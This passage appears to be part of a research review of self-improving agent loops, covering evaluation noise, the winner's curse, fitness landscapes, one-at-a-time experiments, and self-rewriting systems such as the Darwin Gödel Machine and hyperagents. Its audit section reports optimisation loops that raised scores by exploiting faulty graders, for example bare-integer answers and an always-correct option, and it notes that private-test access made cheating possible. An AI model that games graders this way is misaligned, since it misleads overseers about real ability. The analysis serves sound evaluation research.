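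The same noise affects the choices inside a loop. Zeng and colleagues tested whether proposers produce anything worth keeping. They had a language model write 100 skills, which are short written instructions for an agent, and tested each skill 16 times on each of ten tasks that the model had not seen when it wrote the skills. A random skill gave a success rate of 49.2%. Picking the skill that scored best on each task raised the estimate to 61.8%, but the same calculation on 100 simulated skills of identical quality gave 58.4%, so most of the rise came from selecting lucky results. The remaining 3.4 points are the evidence that some skills were better than others.

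They also highlight one skill that averaged 57.5% across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average skill. This is weaker evidence because, with 160 attempts per skill, the best of 100 identical skills could easily score about eight points above the average by chance.

To test the accept rules, the researchers used a second set of 100 skills on 11 tasks. They gave each rule one or two attempts per skill and used the remaining attempts to estimate which skills were better. A rule that used one attempt picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time. The rules built into GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, two of the methods in the study, did so 48.6% of the time with two attempts. Language models that judged the full record of an attempt did no better, at 45.4% to 49.0%. This test is harder than real use, where a loop usually averages over many tasks before it decides.

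Zeng and colleagues also studied complete loops. They took eight runs each of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite on Terminal-Bench and retested every version on the 18 tasks that the loop had used to choose it, with eight attempts per task instead of one. The loops had recorded improvements of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but in the retests the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. Because the tasks were the same, an unlucky sample of new tasks can't explain the difference. The agents had happened to do well on the attempts that the loop used to decide what to keep.

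### Where the large gains came from

Some papers report gains of 10 to 40 points, far too large to be noise of this kind. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains on 12 benchmarks and found that many came from an *evaluation shortcut*, a behaviour that raises the score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. Even a noisy test can detect the effect of a shortcut, because the shortcut raises the score on most tasks at once.

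They read the evolved prompts and skills, chose the one instruction that seemed most responsible for each gain, and added it to the original agent as a single rule, usually one sentence. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above three points, that rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain. When they repaired the faulty graders and rescored the evolved versions, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

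These are the results for one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, in points:

| Benchmark | What raised the score | Gain from the full method | Gain from one rule | Gain of the full method after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Writing values, because the grader read formulas as empty cells | 38.4 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Answering with a bare whole number | 39.5 | 57.8 | 2.5 |
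| LiveMathematicianBench | Choosing an option that was correct whenever it appeared | 36.8 | 9.7 | −1.2 |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | Leaving out units and explanations | 21.1 | 21.4 | −0.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions that draw on several articles) | Giving the shortest possible answer | 6.7 | 12.6 | 5.5 |

The AIME result is the clearest. The original agent scored 11.5% under the released grader, which accepted only a bare whole number, and 80.3% under the repaired grader. It could already solve most of the problems, and the loop had mainly improved how it formatted its answers.

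Some questions in LiveMathematicianBench included an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. This option was the right answer in all 85 questions where it appeared. Adding a single sentence that told the model to choose it recovered only about a quarter of the evolved skill's gain, because the model often didn't follow the instruction. The evolved skill gave a reason for choosing the option and repeated the instruction just before the final answer, so the loop had found both the shortcut and a way to state it that the model was more likely to follow.

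Some of the gains were real. On HotpotQA, 5.5 to 7.6 points remained after the repair, because GEPA had improved how the agent searched for articles. Better search also explains gains of about 8 to 13 points on HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark in which the audit found no shortcut. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, two methods that edit the harness raised the scores of two models by 16 to 32 points. The original agent remembered only its last two steps, and changing that setting alone raised the score by 29 points. An improvement this large was easy for the loop to find.

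The researchers wrote each rule after reading the evolved text, so the audit shows only that one rule was enough to produce a gain. Other parts of the text may also have helped.

The study has other limits, most of which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. Its experiments on choosing between candidates all use Terminal-Bench. It does not cover methods that update the model's weights. Future models might behave more consistently, although noise on Terminal-Bench was about the same for all three models tested there.

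The most important exception may be searches for a better program, where the program itself solves the task. A deterministic program gives the same output every time, and rerunning it usually takes little compute, so a candidate is much less likely to score well by luck. Zeng and colleagues cite steady progress from such searches in code for graphics processors, abstract puzzles and Atari games, but leave open whether resolution limits these searches too. A deterministic test can still contain a shortcut, since the faulty spreadsheet grader would have misread the same formulas every time.

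### More attempts for the same budget

Like a memory module, a harness revised by a loop should beat plain retries with the same budget. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using Terminal-Bench and three base models. They either revised one harness, shared by all the tasks, over five rounds or kept the original harness and made five independent attempts at each task.

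When the agent could not see the tests that grade its work, the original harness solved 68.2% of the tasks on average and the evolved harness solved 67.4%. An agent that made five attempts and chose which one to submit solved 72.3%. When the tests were visible, the agent with five attempts had an advantage because it could submit any attempt that passed. A fairer comparison counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds. By that measure, harness evolution solved 79.0%, independent attempts solved 82.0%, and an agent that revised its previous attempt each time solved 87.1%.

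The researchers also divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for improving the harness, 10 for selecting the best version and 34 for the final test. The average score on the final test was 63.2% before and after the changes. This rules out a very large improvement, but 34 tasks and two runs per model are too few to rule out a gain of two or three points.

Harness changes helped much more in long games with unfamiliar rules. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, an agent that could revise its memory, skills and tools while playing raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents wrote useful tools, such as one for comparing successive screens. On five other long games and simulations, the gains were 6.4 points with Opus 4.8 and 3.9 with GPT-5.4. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little room for a better harness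 to help, since a simple one is already enough for most of the tasks the models can solve. The games leave more room and give detailed feedback on progress. But the agent adapted its harness to one game at a time, so these results don't show that the changes would help in another game.

A study of robots also reached a mixed conclusion. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models write programs to control a robot and save useful routines in a library for later tasks. The researchers compared one long session on a task with three short ones that used the same total time, and repeated whole runs to see how much the results depended on luck. A separate program graded the finished policy from starting positions the agent had never seen.

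On RoboLab, the hardest set of simulated tasks, three short sessions scored higher than one long session by 1.6 points for GPT-5.6-sol and 2.8 for Gemini-3.6-flash. Those two models usually had their first success within the length of a short session. The other three models needed longer, and dividing their time lowered their scores by 5 to 24 points. The library added an average of 12.0 points where a model already succeeded 30% to 80% of the time, but only 0.9 points where it succeeded more often. In some settings, therefore, the agents learned something they did not get from extra attempts alone.

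### How lucky the winners are

Hu and Tang measured more directly how much luck affected a loop's choices. In each round, Qwen models wrote four new versions of their own instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC) and messages from bank customers (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The researchers used 600 held-out items per task to measure how good the chosen instructions really were.

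Their model describes the *winner's curse*, the tendency of whichever candidate looks best to have been lucky as well as good. Suppose the true effects of the candidates in one round have a standard deviation of s, and the error specific to each score has a standard deviation of e. The part of a candidate's lead over the round's average that is likely to be real is

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

In the example with 40 tasks, e is about 7.9 points. If the candidates' true effects differ with a standard deviation of 2 points, h² is about 0.06. A candidate that scores 10 points above its round's average is then only about 0.6 points better in reality. Hu and Tang selected candidates on 16 items and found that between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead was real, depending on the model and task.

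They then ran a larger study, with hypotheses and tests fixed in advance. After a full run with 16 selection items, the loop's own score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, the loops' own scores with 16 items rose by an average of 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

Early improvements were often real. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from a one-sentence instruction, it gained 37 to 39 points on TREC, nearly all of them in the first round. But when it started from an already competent instruction, the reported gains from loops with 16 items were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. GEPA's reported gains were also too high when Hu and Tang started it from its own best program. With 16 validation items, the reported gain was 25.0 points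 on each task, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

In these experiments, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instruction, and the average rewrite made it worse in every setting. Even a perfect accept rule would have had few improvements to accept. This counts against the Resolution Hypothesis as a general claim that the bottleneck is identifying improvements rather than proposing them. Its own evidence that better skills existed on Terminal-Bench was a gain of 3.4 points, with a free choice among 100 skills for each task. Loops seem to need better proposals as well as better tests.

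Stricter accept rules did not solve the problem either. With 16 items, requiring a standard paired significance test reduced the final gain on TREC by 7.4 points for one model and 12.3 for another, compared with keeping whichever version scored higher. Choosing a candidate on half of the items and confirming it on the other half finished 1.6 points behind that simple rule on average, a difference that could be chance. The strict rules rejected many real early gains, and lock-in may already have made the simple rule more cautious than it looks. The comparison did not include PACE.

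### What better testing costs

The most direct remedy is a larger test. Increasing the number of selection items from 16 to 256 raised the final held-out gain on TREC by 10.5 points for one model and 6.4 for another, but it required 16 times as many evaluations and made no clear difference on GSM8K. When GEPA had a fixed budget, the larger test did not help, because the smaller one left enough computation for about ten times as much search. The Darwin Gödel Machine limits the computation by testing candidates on progressively larger sets of tasks.

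Repeating each test reduces the effect of the agent's randomness on the score. Zeng and colleagues ran SkillOpt-Lite with 16 attempts at every validation task instead of one. The average final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best of the 16 runs rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, an ordinary candidate sometimes scored as high as 80% by luck, and the loop then stalled within four rounds because no later candidate could beat that score. This is good evidence that low resolution holds some loops back, but validation took 16 times as much computation.

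If the aim is only to find out how much the agent has improved, a small audit needs far fewer evaluations. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 items would normally use on its candidates. The audit removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Measuring a gain of a few points would still take a few hundred items. The audit also has to stay separate from the loop, because its items are no longer held out once its results influence which changes the loop keeps.

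Developers can learn more from the runs they already have by measuring what the agent does along the way. Zeng and colleagues counted how often an agent ran its checks in a way that let it see any errors. The variance of this measure was 13 to 57 times smaller than that of the final pass-or-fail result, and collecting it took almost no extra resources. The measure can show that a change has altered how the agent checks its work, but an agent that checks its work better does not necessarily solve more tasks. A loop that selected candidates on this measure might only produce agents that run more checks.

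None of these measures corrects a faulty grader. To correct one, someone has to read the accepted changes and work out why they raised the score, as Zeng and colleagues did by hand for each suspicious instruction. Some of their repairs were simple, such as recalculating a spreadsheet before grading it. Others required two language models to agree that an answer had the right meaning, which makes every test more expensive and can introduce new errors.

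## Can testing one change at a time miss the best design?

Testing one change at a time can stop well short of the best design even when every score is exact. Suppose an agent starts with a score of 50 and its developers have three mechanisms to try. A adds 2 points whatever else the agent has. B alone lowers the score by 1 point and C alone doesn't change it, but B and C together add 8 points. For example, B might be a planner that reuses old plans, and C the memory that stores them. B and C have an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one change depends on which other changes are present.

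A loop that keeps a change only if it raises the score accepts A and reaches 52. It then rejects B, which would lower the score to 51, and C, which would leave it at 52. Testing the three in another order, or testing B and C again later, gives the same result. All eight combinations show what the loop has missed:

| None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
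| 50 | 52 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 58 | 60 |

The loop has gained 2 of the 10 available points. Each extra mechanism doubles the number of combinations, so 20 mechanisms give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing every combination at one test an hour would take about 120 years, but one pass of the loop takes only 21 tests, including the baseline.

A more lenient accept rule would solve this particular problem. If the loop also kept changes that left the score the same, it would accept C, and the next time it tried B, the score would rise from 52 to 60. But if C lowered the score by even a tenth of a point, the loop would still reject it.

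### Climbing a rugged landscape

Biologists and computer scientists study this kind of search with a *fitness landscape*, which gives every combination of parts a score. Two combinations are neighbours if a single change turns one into the other. A *local optimum* is a combination that no single change can improve, such as A by itself in the example. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (Nowak and Krug, 2015) studies "adaptive walks", which move only to better neighbours and stop at the first local optimum they reach.

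Where a walk stops can depend on which change it tries first. *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) gives an example with three parts, each on or off. With all three off, the score is 0.47. A walk that first turns on part one reaches 0.83, and no further change helps. A walk that first turns on part three can climb to 0.50, then 0.53, then 0.70, where no single change raises the score.

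The NK model makes it possible to vary how much the parts interact. It has N parts, and the contribution of each depends on its own state and the states of K others. For every combination of those K + 1 states, the model draws the contribution w at random between 0 and 1. The total score is the average:

W = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

With K = 0, each part has one better state regardless of the rest, so there is a single peak and every walk reaches it. A random starting point has, on average, half of its parts in the worse state, so the walk takes an average of N/2 steps.

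With K = N − 1, changing any part redraws every contribution, so the scores of neighbouring combinations are independent. A combination is a local optimum if it scores higher than all N of its neighbours, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1), so 20 parts have about 2²⁰/21, or 50,000, local optima. Each step of a walk roughly halves the share of neighbours that score higher, so the length of the walk grows only with the logarithm of N. For 20 parts, ln N is about 3, compared with 10 steps when the parts don't interact.

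Kauffman and Weinberger also simulated the cases in between. These are their averages for 16 parts and random starting points:

| K | Steps before stopping | Final score | Local optima found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 0.70 | 26 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 0.71 | 184 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 0.68 | 1,109 |
| 15 | 3.3 | 0.65 | 4,370 |

A few interactions between parts make the loop stop after fewer improvements but raise the final score, because parts that suit each other can do better than independent ones. A loop that stops early may therefore still have done well. But the final score drops when a large number of parts all interact. With 96 parts, the average final score is 0.66 without interactions and 0.58 when every part affects every other, compared with 0.5 for a random combination.

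Even on a completely random landscape, climbing finds better designs than guessing. Nowak and Krug find that a greedy walk, which always moves to the best neighbour, takes only 1.72 steps on average. Yet by their formula, a greedy walk with 20 parts would finish above about 98% of all combinations, leaving some 20,000 better ones. According to *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017), walks that take the smallest available improvement can end higher than greedy walks when each part interacts with a random set of others.

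The pattern of interactions matters as well as their number. Nowak and Krug analyse landscapes in which the parts form separate blocks and interact only within their own block, so the search splits into small independent problems. If 20 mechanisms fell into five known blocks of four, developers could find the best design by testing 16 combinations per block, or 80 in total. This is a good argument for fixed interfaces like Goertzel's Module Spaces, provided they keep interactions local.

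The NK model shows how interactions can trap a blind search. It can't predict how often a real loop will get trapped, because it draws its effects at random, while engineers choose mechanisms they expect to work together.

### When the simple method works well

In 1926, Edward John Russell, head of the Rothamsted agricultural research station in England, advised experimenters to investigate one question at a time. R. A. Fisher, a statistician he had hired, argued for changing several factors at once, and most textbooks since then have recommended Fisher's approach. A *full factorial* experiment tests every combination of the factors. A *fractional factorial* experiment tests a balanced selection of combinations, with each factor on in half of the tests. Experimenters then use the average results to decide which factors to keep.

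A fractional test can make an interaction look like the effect of a single factor. Suppose the developers in the example test only four combinations and get these scores: 50 with no changes, 51 with A and B, 52 with A and C, and 58 with B and C. The two tests with A average 51.5 and the two without it average 54, so A appears to lower the score by 2.5 points. This happens because the only test that combined B and C left out A. The developers would keep B and C, drop A and end up at 58. The other balanced selection (A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three together) would lead them to 60. Either way, they would do better than the loop did with the same number of tests.

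On real data, the comparison usually gives the opposite result. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003), in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, used data from 27 published full factorial experiments, mostly on industrial processes, with 66 measured outcomes. Because the data covered every combination, they could simulate both methods and see how close each came to the best result. Their one-at-a-time method started from a random combination, changed each factor in turn, and kept whatever had worked best so far. Both methods used the same number of tests. On the scale below, 0% is the average of all combinations and 100% is the best one. The results assume exact measurements.

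| Share of the factors' effects due to interactions | One at a time | Fractional factorial |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 100% | 99% |
| 10% to 25% | 96% | 90% |
| 25% to 50% | 86% | 67% |
| Over 50% | 80% | 39% |

Interactions hurt both methods, but they hurt the fractional test much more because it cannot separate them from the effects of single factors. The one-at-a-time method never identifies an interaction, but it still benefits from many of them because it keeps whatever works with the current settings.

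One experiment was on a sprayed ceramic coating, where lower porosity is better. The average porosity over all 16 combinations was about 5.5%, and the lowest was 1.02%. The fractional test always led to 2.13% or 2.17%. The one-at-a-time method sometimes ended at those values too, but it often found the best combination and averaged 1.5%.

Daniel Frey and Hungjen Wang later developed a theory of why this works, which Frey (2008), in *Experimentation and Robust Design of Engineering Systems*, summarises. Their model gives each of n factors a *main effect*, its average effect over all settings of the others, and gives each pair of factors an interaction. Both are random, with standard deviations σ_M and σ_I. If measurements are exact, the chance that the first test sets a factor the way its main effect favours is

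P = 1/2 + (1/π) × arcsin(σ_M / √(σ_M² + (n − 1)σ_I²))

Without interactions, P is 100%. In his lecture on this work (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Lec 18*, 2008), Frey says that interactions in engineering systems are typically about a quarter the size of main effects. P is then about 83% for 7 factors and 74% for 20. A factor set against its main effect may still be in the better position, because its interactions with the other current settings can outweigh the main effect. Frey reports that for 7 factors, the whole procedure gets about 80% of the way to the best design in 8 tests, while a full factorial takes 128.

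The simple method therefore does well when developers want an improvement more than an explanation, can run only about one test per factor, and face mostly main effects and pairwise interactions. When measurements are noisy, Frey and colleagues add that either the error should be less than a quarter of the factor effects or interactions should account for more than a quarter of them. None of their experiments had more than six factors, and they warn against applying their figures to larger systems. The theory also leaves out effects that occur only when three or more factors combine.

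Frey reports in his lecture that the starting point also matters, and much more than the order of the tests. His simulated experiments start with a random half of the factors switched on, whereas a system built one mechanism at a time starts with none. In the worked example, a single pass in random order reaches 60 five times out of eight if it starts from a random combination, but always stops at 52 if it starts from nothing. So Frey's results are probably too optimistic for a loop like Goertzel's.

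### Could twenty mechanisms work only together?

B and C depend only on each other. Goertzel raises a harder version of the problem as an objection to his own proposal. He says general intelligence may be so holistic that 20 key mechanisms together perform far better than any 19 of them. If a loop added them one at a time, the first few might improve performance too little to be kept.

His earlier work gives the objection some force. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) describes minds with a different learning mechanism for each kind of memory. Each mechanism runs into problems with too many possibilities to search, so the mechanisms must be connected to help one another. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) imagine a system that has human-level intelligence with all ten of its components, is badly impaired with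 eight, and may hardly do anything with six or seven. They suggest that a simpler, specialised program could beat the incomplete system on any given test, and that developers shouldn't worry much if their intermediate results are unimpressive. They present this as a hypothesis they haven't proved.

In 2026, Goertzel replies that a good component will help on many metrics as soon as it is added, even if it hurts on a few and its full benefit comes later. This allows for a sudden jump at the twentieth mechanism, as long as each of the first nineteen brought some smaller gain. His reply holds only if there is a path to the finished design on which every step improves something the tests measure.

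Separate metrics make such a path more likely, because B could improve one of them even though it loses 1 point overall. A hive also starts with a capable language model, so even its first new mechanism has working abilities to improve. Losing to specialised programs matters less if the hive mainly competes with its own previous version.

Still, the reply is a prediction about how minds work, and it would fail for the system in the 2011 example. If the system can't do much with either six or seven components, adding the seventh makes little measurable difference. If "any good" means that a component helps when added alone, the claim is true by definition, but C then doesn't count as "any good" despite being part of the best design. The loop also can't accept every change that improves at least one metric, because with dozens of metrics, even a useless mechanism will probably raise a few scores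 and lower others.

C is the hard case because it has no effect on any metric until B is added. Under Goertzel's rules, a mechanism stays only if it changes predictions, decisions, learning or results, so the hive would set C aside or reject it. His technique of swapping in a perfect component might help. He proposes it for working out what a test measures, but developers could also give C an ideal planner in place of B and see whether the memory then makes a difference. This takes only a test or two for each suspected partner, but someone has to suspect the right partner and be able to build a perfect version of it, which is easy enough for route planning in a maze and much harder for social judgement.

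### The cost of finding combinations

The available remedies differ greatly in cost, and several would not find B and C at all:

| Remedy | Result in the example | Tests for 20 mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 60 | 1,048,576 |
| Fractional factorial | 58 or 60 | At least 21 |
| Parking and retesting | 52 | Up to 210 |
| Parallel forks that all start from nothing | 52 | About 21 per pass of each fork |
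| Archive of weaker versions | 60, if the search returns to B or C | 190 to try every pair |
| Removal tests on accepted changes | 52 | One per accepted change |
| Bundles of two changes | 60 | 190 to try every pair |

Goertzel would use full factorial tests only for a few mechanisms at a time. Three mechanisms need eight tests. For larger numbers, a fractional factorial design needs fewer tests than a full one, but each mechanism is still on in half of them, so a typical test of 20 mechanisms would run ten new ones together. That would bring back the debugging problem that led Goertzel to add mechanisms one at a time.

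*Parking and retesting* works if one change in the pair helps on its own. If C alone had added one point, the loop would have kept it, and B would have succeeded on the next attempt. Retesting would also have been enough for the ceramic coating. The published measurements contain only one local optimum, so a loop that kept retesting rejected changes would always have reached 1.02%.

*Parallel forks* help when different orders lead to different designs, as in Kauffman and Weinberger's three-part illustration. They don't help with B and C unless a fork starts somewhere else, such as with a team that already uses C. *Using ensemble techniques to advance adaptive one-factor-at-a-time experimentation* (Sudarsanam and Frey, 2011) similarly proposes that engineers run several one-at-a-time experiments from different starting points and combine the conclusions. Richard Loosemore, commenting on the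 essay by Goertzel and Wigmore, suggested choosing the starting point more deliberately. He expected AI developers to keep getting stuck with designs that no small change would improve. He proposed staying close to the design of the human brain, on the theory that evolution has already found a region where small changes work.

An *archive* can keep the version with B even though it scores only 49, and adding C later raises the score to 58. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps such an archive, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the results of a version's descendants to decide whether to build on it. The hard part is choosing which of many poor versions to develop further. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a theoretical model of such agents that avoids this problem by assuming an additive landscape, where a correct change always brings the agent closer to the best design.

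*Removal tests* take out accepted mechanisms one at a time to see whether the agent still needs them. They can't discover B and C, but they can show how much the agent depends on each once both are present. Removing B from the full design lowers the score by 8 points and removing C lowers it by 9, although adding B alone lowered the score by 1 and adding C alone left it unchanged. These losses overlap, so they don't show how to divide the credit. Together with A's 2 points, they add up to 19, while the total gain is only 10.

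A *bundle* is several changes tested together as one candidate. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) describes similar adaptive walks, which make longer jumps over low-scoring combinations and balance the gain against the number of changes. Twenty mechanisms form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and testing them all may be practical if each test needs few resources. Larger bundles require good guesses. If a design needed exactly the right 20 of 40 mechanisms, there would be about 138 billion sets to choose from. A language model that reads the research papers could narrow the choice considerably, since a paper about a planner often describes the memory it needs.

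A bundle can also include a harmful change. Suppose the loop has accepted A and then adds B, C and a fourth mechanism, D, which lowers the score by 3 points. The score still rises from 52 to 57, so the loop keeps all three. Three removal tests would then show that taking out D raises the score to 60.

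## What have agents that rewrite their own code achieved?

An agent that rewrites its own code needs a rule for deciding which rewrites to keep. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two such rules long before language models could write useful code. The first keeps a change only if the agent earns rewards faster afterwards, and the second requires a mathematical proof that the change will help before the agent makes it.

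### A track record or a proof

Schmidhuber and his colleagues developed the *success-story algorithm* in the 1990s. It applies to a system that earns rewards over one long life and can alter its own way of behaving and learning as it goes. The system records the time and its total reward whenever it makes such a change. At later checkpoints, it works out its average reward per hour since each change it has kept, and these averages have to rise from the oldest change to the newest:

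R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v₁))/(t − v₁) < … < (R(t) − R(vₖ))/(t − vₖ)

Here R(t) is the total reward by time t, and v₁ to vₖ are the times of the surviving changes. If the averages are out of order, the system undoes the newest change and checks again.

Suppose a system earns 10 points in its first 100 hours, makes change A, and earns 30 points in the next 100. It has averaged 0.2 points per hour since the start and 0.3 since A, so it keeps A. It then makes change B and earns 20 points in the next 100 hours. Its average is now 0.25 since A and 0.2 since B, so it undoes B.

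This rule never finishes testing a change, since the system can still remove A if rewards slow down later. It also credits A with everything that follows, including later changes that A made possible, so a better way of learning can be kept even if it brings no reward directly. The weakness is that the system has no baseline running alongside it, so if the tasks happen to get easier after a change, the change gets the credit.

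The Gödel machine starts with a description of its hardware, code, environment and goal, written as axioms in a formal logic. One part of its program acts in the world while another searches for proofs. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that switching to the new code now has a higher expected value than keeping the old code, which would continue to search for other rewrites.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from that condition. The old code could still find any other rewrite later, so a proof that switching now is better already takes into account the option of waiting for a better rewrite. If the axioms are sound, the machine never makes a rewrite that it should have put off. The theorem covers only the rewrites the machine makes, and a machine that never finds a useful proof never rewrites itself. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast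 Tree-search*, therefore overstate the result when they describe it as showing that such a program will find a globally optimal solution.

Useful proofs are also very hard to find. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gets an extra tool for running tests. The tool ought to help, but whether it does depends on the model's training and the task, and a tool made for one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would have to derive from axioms what a network with billions of weights will do with the tool. Some useful rewrites may have no proof at all, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

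### Testing instead of proving

Later systems used tests instead of proofs. STOP applies its improvement code to itself and scores each version by how well it improves other programs. Some versions reinvented standard search methods such as genetic algorithms. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), a fixed agent designs and tests other agents, using the results to make better designs. SICA, a coding agent from 2025, solves programming problems and also edits its own code, so it needs no separate designer.

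The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, combines SICA's single agent with an archive. It begins with one simple agent, built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. The program then creates 80 new agents, one per iteration.

Each iteration starts by choosing a parent from the archive at random, with a weight for every agent:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

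Here a is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. With four children, its weight falls to 0.1, slightly below the 0.12 of a childless agent that solved only 30%. The search therefore favours agents that solve more tasks but keeps returning to those with few children.

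A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It reads the parent's code, the log of the failed task, the attempted repair, and the benchmark's private tests for that task. It must propose one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. Access to the private tests makes cheating possible, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no hard-coded answers.

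The program then tests the child in stages. On SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in real Python projects, a child first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.

Every child that can still edit code enters the archive, whatever its score. A low score only makes it less likely to become a parent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A loop that kept only improvements would have discarded both, which is how testing one change at a time can get stuck at a local optimum.

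### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

The best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. A second experiment used Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, with o3-mini solving the exercises. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the small subset that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is the better estimate because most of those exercises were not used to choose the best agent.

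Many of the changes were ones a human engineer would make. The agents learned to view part of a file and replace a few lines instead of overwriting the whole file. They also began making several attempts at a task and using another model call to choose the best. Some of the gain therefore came from using more computation on each task, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run. The experiment had no control in which the original agent made as many attempts.

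These results date from 2025, and both models are now old. The SWE-bench figures use the "Verified" version of the benchmark, which Epoch AI rates as flawed (*SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Faulty tests affect the original agent and its descendants alike, so they don't explain a 30-point rise, but they make 50.0% a poor measure of how many problems the agent can solve.

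Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts of it removed:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit, as in ADAS | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent, as in SICA | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive matters. Without it, a bad edit handicaps every later agent, and the Polyglot run ended with the same score it started with. But this control kept the latest working agent even when it was worse than its parent, so the low score doesn't show that a single line of descent must fail. The greedy version, which always builds on the best agent, did much better.

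A complete SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the control with a fixed editor and the control without an archive cost about $10,000 each. All three ran for the same number of iterations, but nobody knows how the controls would have scored with the larger budget. Zhang and colleagues repeated the complete search only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% on the search subset, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the controls vary about as much, their lower Polyglot scores are probably not due to chance alone.

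The improvements carried over to some new settings better than others. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2%. The agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the original agent's 20.0%. An agent that had evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one that had evolved on all the languages.

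### Did the agents become better at improving themselves?

Comparing the complete search with the fixed-editor control suggests that the agents did become better editors. In the complete search, better agents wrote the later edits, and the final score was 10 or 11 points higher than in the control. Of the new SWE-bench agents, 51.3% could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the control. This isn't a matched test, though, because the editors in the two searches worked on different agents and had different budgets.

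The Polyglot result also has a problem, because the agents used o3-mini to solve the exercises but Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit themselves. When Zhang and colleagues ran the finished Polyglot agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 33.3% of the 225 exercises, compared with 32.0% for the original agent, a difference of three exercises. The method relies on coding skill carrying over to self-modification, and by that standard, 80 rounds of changes had barely improved the agent making them. Editing a large program differs from solving a short exercise, so the agent may have improved in ways Polyglot doesn't measure, but the big rise in the o3-mini score is weak evidence that it became better at improving itself.

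In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure that turns a failure into an instruction never changes and only suits coding. *Hyperagents*, which appeared in March 2026, addressed both limits. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes changes, and it can edit all of this code. The base model, the tasks, the evaluator and (in the main experiments) the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

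In coding, this freedom brought no advantage. Over five runs, the median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, slightly below the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%. It made much more difference in predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and in designing rewards for training a simulated robot. On held-out tests of these two tasks, the hyperagents scored 0.710 and 0.372, compared with 0.0 and 0.213 when the original improver was fixed in place. The researchers also adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions to these tasks by hand, and that version scored 0.590 and 0.348. Its differences from the hyperagents were not statistically significant, so the agents had roughly matched what people achieved by customising the improver.

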